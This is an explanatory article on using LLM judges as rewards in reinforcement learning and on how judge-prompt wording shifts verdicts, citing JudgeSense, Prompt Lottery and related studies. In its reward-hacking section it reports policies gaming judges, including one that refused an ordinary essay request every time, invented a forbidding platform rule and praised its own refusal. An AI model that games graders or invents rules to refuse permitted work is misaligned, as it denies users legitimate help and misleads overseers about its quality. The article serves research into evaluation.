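# LLM judges as reward models in reinforcement learning, and why results depend on the wording of the judge prompt

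## What is an LLM judge, and how does its prompt become a reward?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. An LLM judge is an LLM that grades text. It receives a written instruction, called the judge prompt, along with one or more answers to a task, and returns a verdict, which may be a score, a choice, or a yes or no. Developers use judges to compare finished models and to train new ones. In training, the verdict becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The developer can describe a good answer in a few sentences of English instead of writing a formula for one, so changing those sentences can change the model that training produces.

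### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained. In each round it receives a task, such as "Should cities ban cars from their centers? Write a short essay", and produces one or more answers. A grader scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The process repeats with the next batch of tasks. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a run usually takes thousands or even millions of batches. Most set-ups also keep a frozen copy of the starting model and penalize the policy for drifting away from it. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' output probabilities differ.

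A short program can grade some tasks, for example by comparing a math answer with the key or running code against tests. An essay has no answer key to compare it with. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found it extremely hard to write a rule-based program that grades answers to open-ended questions, and older metrics that measure similarity to a reference text also fail on these questions.

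One way to fill the gap is a scalar reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) built theirs in the standard way, by adding an output layer that produces a single number to a language model and training it on pairs of answers with the better one marked. Such a model has no written instruction, so a developer who decides that essays should be shorter has to gather new comparisons and train it again, whereas with a prompted judge the developer can edit a sentence. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, cited this time saving as one reason for using AI feedback. Scalar reward models also go stale, as Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, because they are trained on the policy's early answers, and its later answers become less and less like those.

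An LLM judge adds to the compute needed for training because a whole language model must process every answer. If the judge reasons at length before scoring, it can use as much compute as the policy. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used four server nodes to train the policy and another four just to run the judge. A judge isn't necessarily more accurate than a trained reward model, either. Lambert notes that judges tend to score lower on benchmarks made for reward models.

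### From written principles to direct rewards

Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic were the first to use reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. They wrote 16 short principles. For each comparison, they gave a language model a conversation, two possible replies and one principle drawn at random, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the answers "(A)" and "(B)". Under one principle, the model had to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. They then trained a scalar reward model on about 183,000 of these comparisons, all on harmlessness, and about 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness. That model scored the policy's replies during reinforcement learning.

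So the written principles influenced the policy only indirectly, but their wording still seems to have mattered. Some of the trained models were too harsh in answering harmful requests, and when Bai and colleagues rewrote the principles to discourage accusatory replies, the models' behavior appeared to improve. The researchers got this impression from reading outputs and did not measure the change.

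Zheng and colleagues then did much to popularize LLM judging and gave it its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". They studied it as a way to evaluate models. They wrote 80 multi-turn questions (MT-Bench), collected votes from experts and the public, and found that GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

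A few months later, Lee and colleagues at Google repeated the two-step recipe and compared it with human feedback. Human raters preferred the RLAIF summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and the summaries from human feedback 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers then dropped the reward model. In their new method, direct-RLAIF, a prompted language model rates every answer during training and the rating is the reward, so the judge prompt affects every reward. Raters preferred these summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. They also preferred them, 60% to 40%, to summaries from a policy whose reward model had learned from a judge of the same size.

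RLAIF has since become "a default method" in research on training language models after their initial training, Lambert writes in the September 2026 version of his book. Judges now grade agents that operate apps and websites, where many tasks are too ambiguous for fixed rules, according to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026). A statistical survey that shares the title of Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), cites work in which GPT-4o supplied a yes-or-no reward for the correctness of medical answers. It is harder to tell how much the big companies rely on judges, because their practice is more opaque than published research. Lambert reports that many of them still regard human data as a major advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. A consistent bias is a problem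 in training because it pushes the policy the same way in every batch.

### The parts of a judge prompt

Here is a short judge prompt for the essay task, invented for illustration and split into its parts.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Role | You are an experienced teacher of writing. |
| Task | Grade the essay below. It answers the question "Should cities ban cars from their centers?" |
| Criteria | Look for a clear position, reasons that support it, and a fair reply to at least one objection. Do not reward length. |
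| Scale | Use whole numbers from 0 to 9. An essay that ignores the question gets 0. An essay that a careful editor would leave alone gets 9. |
| Examples | An essay that takes a position but gives no reasons: 3. An essay with two good reasons and no objection: 6. |
| Reference answer | A strong essay might favor a ban with exemptions for deliveries and disabled drivers, and answer the worry that shops will lose trade. |
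| Answer to be judged | START OF ESSAY (the policy's essay goes here) END OF ESSAY |
| Output format | Reply with the number only. |

Software pastes a new essay into the prompt each time. The question and the reference answer change with the task, and the rest normally stays fixed for the whole run. Real prompts often leave out some of these parts. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) treats the type of judgment, the criteria and the item to be judged as standard inputs, and the reference as optional.

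Including a reference answer in the judge prompt can make a large difference. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten math questions, and with their default prompt it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, the count fell to 3. GPT-4 could solve problems of this kind when asked directly, but the wrong answers it was grading misled it. The output format also matters because it determines whether the judge writes out reasons before the verdict. Lee and colleagues found that asking for reasons consistently raised agreement with human preferences, whereas detailed instructions and worked examples helped only on certain tasks.

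The prompt that Liu and colleagues used in their training runs is structured much like the invented one. It requires an integer score from 0 to 9 and puts markers around the answer. It ranks faithful execution of the user's instruction as the first criterion, followed by helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness. Under its last rule, the judge must treat any answer "adversarially crafted to achieve a high score" as very poor. The team added that rule because policies in their preliminary runs had started to write such answers.

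### Turning a verdict into a number

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, and there are several ways of getting one out of a judge.

The simplest is to ask for a score, as the essay prompt does. A whole number from 0 to 9 is coarse, however, and many essays will tie. There is a way round this. Before a language model outputs a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so software can read off the probability p(x) of each possible score x and take the average:

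s = Σ x·p(x)

where the sum runs over all the scores on the scale and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose that for one essay the judge puts 60% on a 7, 30% on an 8 and 10% on a 6. The expected score is 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.2. For another essay it puts 60% on a 7, 10% on an 8 and 30% on a 6, which comes to 6.8. The most likely score is 7 in both cases, and only the expected score separates the essays. Liu and colleagues use this formula on their 0–9 scale to get a more discriminating reward. Lee and colleagues use it on a scale of 1 to 10 and then rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1. An evaluation method called G-Eval takes the same average over scores from 1 to 5, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits the averaging for its closer match with human ratings, since a single forced number throws away the judge's uncertainty.

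A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one. Here the software reads the probabilities the judge gives to the two possible replies, which are "1" and "2" in the prompts of Lee and colleagues. Because judges tend to favor an answer for its position, they put each pair to the judge twice, with the order swapped, and averaged the results. The effect of position was large in early judges. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning usually commits it to one answer before the verdict, and the probabilities come out close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues got better results when they limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

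Liu and colleagues reward each answer in a group with its win rate, the share of the other answers that it beats. An essay that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7, or about 0.71. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. Eight essays need only eight scores but form 28 pairs, and training with a pairwise judge took Liu and colleagues roughly six times as long. Li and colleagues warn that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4 and still not prefer the first in a direct comparison. They also warn that it may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

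In the remaining form, the judge answers yes or no to each item on a list of criteria, called a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of rubric atomic, meaning that each item covers whether the answer does something, never how well. The criteria in the essay prompt would become three questions: whether the essay takes a position, whether it supports the position with reasons, and whether it replies to an objection. A simple way to get a number is to give each question a weight and add up the weights of the yeses. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, an essay that does everything except reply to an objection earns 5 out of 6, or 0.83.

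### From scores to updates

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one of two algorithms used often in this literature. It makes an answer more or less likely according to the answer's advantage, which is its score minus a baseline, and clips each update so that the policy changes only a little at a time. PPO also trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward, which serves as the baseline.

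Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same task and takes the group's own average as the baseline:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The original work sampled 64 answers per question, and Liu and colleagues sampled 8. If a group has four essays with scores of 7.2, 6.8, 5.0 and 5.0, the mean is 6.0 and the standard deviation is about 1.01, so the advantages are roughly 1.19, 0.79, −0.99 and −0.99. Training makes the first two essays more likely and the last two less likely.

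If a stricter judge prompt takes exactly one point off every essay, the advantages don't change and the policy learns the same thing. The advantages depend on the order of the essays within the group and the relative size of the gaps between their scores, because the division removes the absolute size of the gaps. If all the gaps in the example were a hundred times smaller, so that the scores ran from 5.99 to 6.012, the advantages would be the same. The training signal is therefore just as strong when the judge can barely distinguish the four essays, and much of it may be noise. There is no signal only when every essay in the group gets exactly the same score.

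### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The judge's score is a proxy for what the developer wants, good essays, which nobody can measure directly at the scale of a training run. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy without raising real quality, or while lowering it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. That definition sets no threshold for poor performance. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter one, under which hacking occurs only when the true reward ends up lower than it was before training. Its example is a traffic simulation in which self-driving cars, rewarded for average speed, block the on-ramps of a highway, so traffic on the highway speeds up while the cars on the ramps stand still. Under this stricter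 definition, a policy that improves and then loses half its gains has not hacked its reward, although its developer would still want to know about the loss.

Constitutional AI describes an early case with language models. When Bai and colleagues trained the policy for too long, it began to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

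Catching this requires a second opinion that the policy has not trained against. Researchers use a gold judge, a stronger or independent evaluator that plays no part in scoring the policy during training. The design comes from Gao and colleagues, who could not afford enough human labels and let a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, play the part of the humans. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. As they optimized against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning the curve followed

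R = d (α − β log d)

where R is the gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, α governs the early gains, and β governs how fast over-optimization eats them up. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since worked out a law that also takes in how much preference data trained the proxy. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained from models of 0.6 to 4 billion, it accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation.

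Prompted judges can fail in the same way. Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and fine-tuned smaller models on its scores to serve as judges during the policies' training. When these smaller judges scored without reasoning first, most policies ended up with the maximum reward of 9 from them, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger training judges only delayed the decline, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent it.

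Judges that reasoned before scoring looked far better because the gold scores kept climbing, but Liu and colleagues found that one policy had refused the task in all of the roughly 100 outputs they inspected. Each time, it invented a platform rule that forbade the request and added a note praising its own refusal. One of these requests was for a 350-word essay on habits worth changing. The gold judge gave that refusal a 9 and described it as correct in its reasoning.

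## How far do a judge's verdicts move when its prompt is reworded?

A policy can exploit a judge whose prompt never changes. Even before training starts, a judge may also change its verdict on the same answer because the developer reworded the prompt.

Developers can reword a judge prompt or edit its structure or content. Rewording keeps the request the same, so it shouldn't change any scores. In the essay prompt, for example, "Use whole numbers from 0 to 9" might become "Give a whole-number score between 0 and 9". Edits to structure or content include lengthening the scale, reordering the criteria, replacing numbers with letter grades, and adding a reference answer. Developers often make these edits to change the scores. The distinction isn't sharp, and several experiments on rewording have also changed structure or content.

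A judge can change its verdict even when its prompt stays the same, so measuring the effect of rewording requires two quantities. Paraphrase sensitivity is how often a verdict changes when the instruction is reworded but asks for the same thing. Repeat agreement is how often a judge gives the same verdict when the identical prompt is sent twice. Repeat agreement can fall below 100% because software usually picks each token with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, but small rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic can still change which token that is when two are nearly tied. If a judge changes 15% of its verdicts after a rewording, the rewording caused those changes if repeat agreement is 100%, but it may have had no effect if repeat agreement is 85%.

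A judge's verdicts can vary considerably even when its prompt is not reworded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. At the default temperature, an average of 13.6% of choices differed from the model's majority choice for that question. At temperature zero, the figure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so these decisions were harder than most.

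### Separating wording from noise

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, built a test that separates the two, using 880 items from datasets that people had already labeled. In 250 items, the judge decides whether a statement is factually correct; in 250, it rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5; in 250, it picks the more relevant of two passages for a search query; and in 130, it picks the better of two replies to a question. The team ran 25 judges trained by eight companies, with the temperature at zero for all but one, which doesn't accept the setting.

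Each item comes with two instructions. One of the pairs for factuality reads:

- Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only.
- Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO.

The statement that goes with them is identical to the last character. The judge receives each instruction twice and so returns four verdicts on every item. The Judge Sensitivity Score, or JSS, is the share of items on which the verdicts match across the two wordings. The main measure is

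ΔJSS = agreement across wordings − repeat agreement

If a judge's verdicts match on 80% of items across wordings and on 95% when the prompt stays the same, ΔJSS is −0.15. This means that rewording the prompt changes 15 more verdicts per hundred than repeating it does. ΔJSS doesn't measure correctness, so a judge that is wrong about every item in the same way under both wordings gets a perfect score.

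The subtraction keeps ordinary noise from counting as sensitivity to wording, but it can also hide sensitivity that is really there. Suppose that for some item a judge gives answer k with probability p(k) under one wording and q(k) under the other. Two verdicts match across wordings with probability Σ p(k)q(k). Two verdicts on the same prompt match with probability Σ p(k)² under the first wording and Σ q(k)² under the second. Subtracting the average of the last two from the first gives

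ΔJSS = −½ Σ (p(k) − q(k))²

for that item, and the benchmark averages over items. Now let a rewording lower the probability of "yes" from 60% to 40%. At temperature zero the judge always returns the likelier answer, so the verdict goes from a certain yes to a certain no, and ΔJSS is −1. If the software samples the answer instead, agreement across wordings is 0.48, repeat agreement is 0.52, and ΔJSS is only −0.04. The wording has had exactly the same effect on the model in both cases.

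On coherence, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, reproduced all of its ratings when the prompt was the same and 66.8% of them when the wording changed. The difference gives it a ΔJSS of −0.332, the worst in the study. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash reproduced only 62.8% of its ratings when the wording changed, but its ΔJSS is −0.002 because it reproduced only 63.0% of them on the identical prompt. Despite its near-zero ΔJSS, the DeepSeek judge would be no steadier than the Llama one as a source of rewards.

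Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from a judge on a task where its repeat agreement is below 0.90. This rule removes 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task. It biases the results somewhat because it filters on one of the two terms in the measure. It makes the largest effect look slightly larger, with an average for coherence of −0.181 instead of −0.158. None of the main conclusions depend on the rule.

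The way a judge is run can also distort the measure. When the team ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness (software that wraps a model to carry out tasks) and sent it items in batches of fifty, repeat agreement on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560. ΔJSS went from −0.206 to −0.124, which looks like an improvement even though the judge had become less dependable in both respects. Anyone using the measure has to read it alongside repeat agreement, and take both from the set-up in which the judge will run.

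### What a rewording costs

Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks.

| Task | What the judge returns | Judges counted | Average ΔJSS | Clearly larger than 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | A rating from 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 24 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | A or B | 20 | −0.045 | Not established |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 | −0.034 | Not established |

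The last column concerns whether the loss exceeds two percentage points, the smallest loss the team considered to matter in practice. They used this threshold because an average below zero proves little, since the formula above can never be positive and is zero only if two wordings produce exactly the same probabilities. They disclose that they chose the threshold after seeing the first judge's results. They also grouped the judges by vendor, because models from one company share training data and methods, so similar results from the seven Alibaba models among the 25 judges are not independent evidence. All four tasks cleared the threshold before the grouping, but only coherence and factuality did afterwards.

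The averages cover wide differences between judges. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most stable, with a ΔJSS of −0.062, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least stable. Gemini's repeat agreement was 0.902, barely above the cut-off, so subtracting it may make Gemini look more stable than it is. Even so, Gemini's ratings matched across wordings 84% of the time, compared with 67% for Llama. Larger models were not consistently more stable, at least within one family. Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored −0.060, −0.042 and −0.044 on factuality, and the 14-billion-parameter model was also the most stable of the three on relevance.

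The instructions in JudgeSense are short. One for coherence begins "Rate the coherence of this text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent)". A judge prompt for training may include a page of criteria. The extra detail could make verdicts more stable or add more phrases that affect them, and these results don't show which. The judges tested also include no OpenAI model and are mostly small or mid-sized. No person independently checked that the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs call for the same judgment. Bellibatlu and colleagues verified only that the instructions call for the same labels, in the same direction and with the same subject, and they published all the templates.

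They have reason to be careful, because they withdrew their first version after reviewers found serious faults. Its 75 items were written into the program's source code, although the paper described them as coming from established benchmarks. The correct answer came first in every comparison, so a judge that always replied "A" would get a perfect score on them. One factuality instruction asked whether the text contained errors, which reversed the meaning of "yes", so a judge that answered both versions correctly was recorded as contradicting itself. This inflated every judge's measured disagreement between wordings by about the same amount, which revealed that the flaw was in the test. The rebuilt version shows the judge every comparison in both orders and contains no reversed questions.

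### When individual scores move and averages don't

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), from the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports a larger experiment on rewording. The researchers took established judge prompts for several kinds of task and had a language model write four paraphrases of each, which came to 825 conditions across five judges and 12 datasets. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all the verdicts match and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 across five runs of an unchanged prompt at a temperature close to zero, but 0.24 across the paraphrases. A breakdown by type of task in the same paper averages 0.40, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but both figures are far below 0.89.

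Some of the paraphrases may have changed the question. For example, "Is the response understandable?" became a question about whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend", but a clumsy reply can be understandable without being easy to read. Human annotators who compared the prompts in pairs rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100, which is high but leaves room for some difference in meaning.

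To see how much people would vary, Subasic and colleagues also hired ten annotators to rate 650 items using the same reworded instructions, and the annotators' kappa was 0.80. The paper describes the human figures as rescaled to run from 0 to 1 but doesn't say this of the judges' figures, so the gap between the annotators' 0.80 and the judges' 0.24 may be slightly smaller than it looks. Still, earlier research they cite found that paraphrasing the guidelines for human annotators lowered kappa by only about 0.1.

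Although the judges' scores moved this much, they still tracked human opinion under all the wordings. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the correlation between judge and human scores was between 0.42 and 0.49 for the original prompts, and the best paraphrase improved it by at most 0.02. No single wording was best on every dataset. Automatic search, by contrast, is designed to find the prompts at the extremes. A correlation over hundreds of items can stay the same while many individual scores change, as long as the changes improve about as many scores as they worsen.

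Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the bank Wells Fargo found the same pattern in *Who Judges the Judge?*, which tests small panels chosen from a pool of ten judges. They had the judges rate how complete summaries were, then repeated the ratings with a slightly different prompt. About 30% of the scores moved by one point. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they also compared the scores with human ones. In 439 of 495 cases, the prompt made no difference to whether the judge matched the human score, and in the other 56 only one of the two prompts produced a match. This is a lenient test, because the 439 include cases where neither score matched the human one, and those two scores may have differed from each other. The second prompt also left out the list of valid scores, so it changed the content as well as the wording, and the comparison doesn't subtract the changes that would have come from rerunning the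 same prompt.

Li, Wang and colleagues take their result as a sign of robustness, while Subasic and colleagues take a similar one as a warning. Both readings are reasonable, for different uses. Someone measuring a finished model's average score over a thousand answers can tolerate individual scores that shift in both directions when the prompt is reworded. In training, each answer's score becomes a reward, so a stable average is less reassuring.

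Even averages can mislead if the models being compared have similar scores. Subasic and colleagues had one judge rank four models under each of the five wordings, with 100 answers per task. When the judge rated the correctness of answers to factual questions, a model's place in the ranking changed in 43% of the comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. When it rated open-ended conversation from one of the datasets, the ranking never changed. This is surprising because judgments of individual answers were steadier for correctness than for open-ended quality. A likely explanation is that the four models were nearly tied on the factual questions, so a few changed verdicts could reorder them.

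Yagubyan tested rewording on a much smaller scale, with ten questions and two judges. One prompt began by casting the judge as "an impartial judge". The other asked it to "act as a fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions, so here too the second prompt was more than a paraphrase. Each judge made 20 choices per question under each prompt, and the majority choice changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 question-judge pairs. Yagubyan estimates that a majority of 20 choices agrees with the majority of 50 about 97% of the time, so noise alone is unlikely to explain all five changes. But with only 20 pairs, the true rate could easily be half as large or nearly twice as large.

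### Changing the scale, the order or the reference answer

Early studies of judge prompts compared prompts that differed by more than a paraphrase. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested 13 judges on trivia questions, where human graders almost always agree, so that they could attribute any inconsistency to the judge. They found the judges sensitive to the length and complexity of the prompt. *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* compared prompt templates on two human-preference datasets used for training, one of summaries and one of helpful replies, and reported that the template significantly affected how well judges performed. Neither study set out to isolate a single feature of the prompt.

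*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) measures how a judge's scores change when its prompt is altered. The researchers, at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, had noticed the problem while using a judge to score a financial adviser chatbot. When they added one example of an answer worth 4 points, the scores of unrelated answers shifted. For the experiment, they started from a prompt that describes each score from 1 to 5 in ascending order and changed one thing at a time. They listed the descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer labeled as worth 5. The table shows how many scores changed for two of their five judges on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers that people had also scored.

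| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions from 5 down to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Descriptions in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letter grades | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Reference answer worth 5 | 45.5% | 36.5% |

Most score changes were small. With the descriptions in descending order, the GPT-4o scores that changed moved by about 1.2 points on average. Some combinations changed far more scores than those in the table. For example, using Roman numerals changed 52% of Qwen3-32B's scores on one set of 320 answers. Larger judges were generally more consistent. JudgeSense did not find this among the Qwen3 models, but the two studies tested different prompt changes.

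These percentages include some run-to-run noise. Li, Dou and colleagues relied on temperature zero to make the scoring deterministic, but their prompt has the judge write feedback before it gives a score, so one early difference in the text can change the score. In JudgeSense, also at temperature zero, agreement between repeat runs on a five-point scale ranged from 63% to 100%. Without repeat runs of the original prompt, we can't tell how much of GPT-4o's 16% to 24% is due to order and labels. There is less doubt about the 46% for Qwen3-8B.

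Scores can change without getting worse. When the descriptions were in descending order, nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores changed, but their rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.509 to 0.522. Random order raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.567 to 0.595 and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 0.509 to 0.483. On the same answers, Roman numerals helped GPT-4o a little and hurt DeepSeek-V3. A developer therefore can't assume that a formatting change that helps one judge will help another.

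The reference answer is a separate case because it gives the judge new information. It changed more of GPT-4o's scores than any other edit, and the judges generally agreed best with people when the reference was worth 5. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted fewer wrong answers to math questions when it had a reference solution. But when Li, Dou and colleagues supplied a reference worth only 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, several judges tended to give the answer they were grading a score similar to the reference's. A developer who adds a mediocre sample to illustrate a score of 3 may therefore get many more 3s.

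Changing the format of a judge's reply doesn't always have a large effect on its verdicts. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge decided whether a chatbot in each of 300 conversations had agreed with a claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. When told to reply in a different format and give its evidence and reasons before the verdict, it reached the same verdict in 92% of the conversations. The 24 changes went in various directions, which the researchers attribute to ambiguous conversations. Replacing the judge with another model changed more verdicts, as other models agreed with it 77% to 90% of the time. The judge was large, with 397 billion parameters, and had three labels to choose from.

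### Is the sensitivity an artifact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of language models' reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring methods. For example, if a test expects the answer "B" and a reworded question leads the model to write "the second option", a program that looks for the letter marks the answer wrong. The model then appears to have lost its ability, although only the phrasing of its answer has changed.

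In one study, seven models answered questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 wordings, and their answers were scored both by the traditional method and by an LLM judge that compared them with the correct answers. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method uses the probability the model assigns to each option. Under that method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The judge also made the rankings of the models far more consistent across wordings, and human graders who checked a sample of the answers mostly agreed with it. For math problems, the traditional method was a rule-based program that could recognize equivalent expressions, and it was about as stable as the judge. This supports the argument that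 rigid scoring had caused the large variation elsewhere.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this experiment varied the question put to the model under test but kept the judge's own prompt fixed. It shows that a judge can handle differences in how other models phrase their answers, but not how much the judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its own prompt. That question becomes more pressing as judges replace the old scoring programs. Bellibatlu and colleagues add that a judge in their benchmark picks from a few fixed labels, which leaves little room for the kind of mismatch that Hua and colleagues describe.

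Formatting can't explain the most important result, but it may have affected others. JudgeSense counts a reply that fits none of the labels as a disagreement, which is a form of rigid matching. On coherence, such replies made up less than 1% of the total for every judge, so they can't account for a loss of 18 points. They were more common on relevance, especially for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where 33% of replies were unusable under one set of wordings and 12% under the other. JudgeSense excluded that result because its repeat agreement was too low, but kept Gemma 4 31B, which had 9% unusable replies on the same task. The small average effect on relevance may therefore be partly due to formatting.

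The judges in the experiment by Hua and colleagues also had an easier job than most judges in training, because they were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether another answer meant the same. Subasic and colleagues found that judging an answer against a reference or a source document was among the steadier tasks when they reworded the judge's prompt, though steadiness varied between models. For correctness, kappa was 0.85 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 0.20 for a small Qwen model.

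### Why ratings move more than choices

In JudgeSense, rewording the prompt reduced agreement about three times as much on coherence, the only task with a rating scale, as on the next most sensitive task. Coherence had the largest loss for 14 of the 16 judges with usable results on every task. The scale itself explains part of this. Most disagreements were between neighboring ratings, and when Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped ratings of 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the average loss on coherence fell from 0.181 to 0.074. That was still the largest loss of the four tasks, but only about 1.3 times the loss on factuality. A different cutoff would give a somewhat different figure.

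A longer scale could produce this because it has more boundaries for a small shift to cross. If a judge's internal estimate of an essay's quality is 3.4 under one wording and 3.6 under another, its rating on a five-point scale goes from 3 to 4, but its answer to whether the essay is better than a 2 is yes both times. This explanation rests on the natural assumption that the judge has such an internal estimate. If it does, the rewording shifts the estimate just as much when the judge answers yes or no, even though the verdict stays the same.

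Subasic and colleagues found a similar pattern. Verdicts were identical more often with two options than with a longer scale (32% against 14%), as expected when there are fewer ways to differ. After correcting for chance, however, agreement was lower with two options (a kappa of 0.21) than with the longer scales (0.28). Their yes-or-no questions covered qualities such as whether a reply in a conversation is interesting, which is at least as vague as coherence. So a developer who replaces a vague rating with an equally vague yes-or-no question will see fewer changed verdicts, but the judge's interpretation of the task may be no more stable.

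The variation that the scale doesn't explain is probably related to how sure the judge is. A rewording most easily overturns a verdict when the judge was nearly undecided. Coherence was also the task on which judges did worst. Only six of the 25 matched the human rating more than 40% of the time, and a judge that always answered 4 would have matched it 35% of the time. Yagubyan's second prompt likewise caused the most trouble on questions where the verdict was already unstable. These are correlations, and nobody in these studies varied a judge's certainty while holding everything else constant.

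Comparisons may have another benefit, because a rewording that lowers both answers' ratings equally doesn't change which one the judge picks, just as it doesn't change GRPO's advantages. JudgeSense can't confirm this, because it tests ratings and choices on different items, and its measure doesn't distinguish a shift that affects all answers from one that affects only a few.

Choices can also be unreliable when the two answers are nearly equal in quality. In Yagubyan's main experiment, the judges' average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. Their choices were unanimous on about a third of the questions and almost evenly split on a few others. Answers that one policy writes to the same task are often this close. Yagubyan collected both ratings and choices for the same answers, as a fair comparison requires, but tried the second prompt only on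 the choices.

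## How does the wording of a judge prompt affect the trained model?

The wording of a judge prompt affects the policy only through the rewards. Under GRPO, a new wording matters only if it changes how the answers in a group score relative to one another.

Suppose the policy writes four essays on banning cars, A to D, ordered from worst to best, and the judge scores them 5, 6, 7 and 8. The table shows the advantages that result if a new prompt changes the scores in various ways.

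| Effect of the new prompt | Scores of A, B, C, D | Advantages of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5, 6, 7, 8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Every score rises by 1 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Scoring becomes coarser | 7, 7, 7, 8 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| A gains 3 points for its format | 8, 6, 7, 8 | 0.90, −1.51, −0.30, 0.90 |
| Every essay gets the same score | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

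With the coarser prompt, the judge gives the three weaker essays the same score, so training discourages C, the second best, as strongly as A, the worst. When A gains three points for its tidy headings, training reinforces it as strongly as the best essay. Training also starts to discourage C, even though C's score hasn't changed, because A's extra points raised the group mean above 7.

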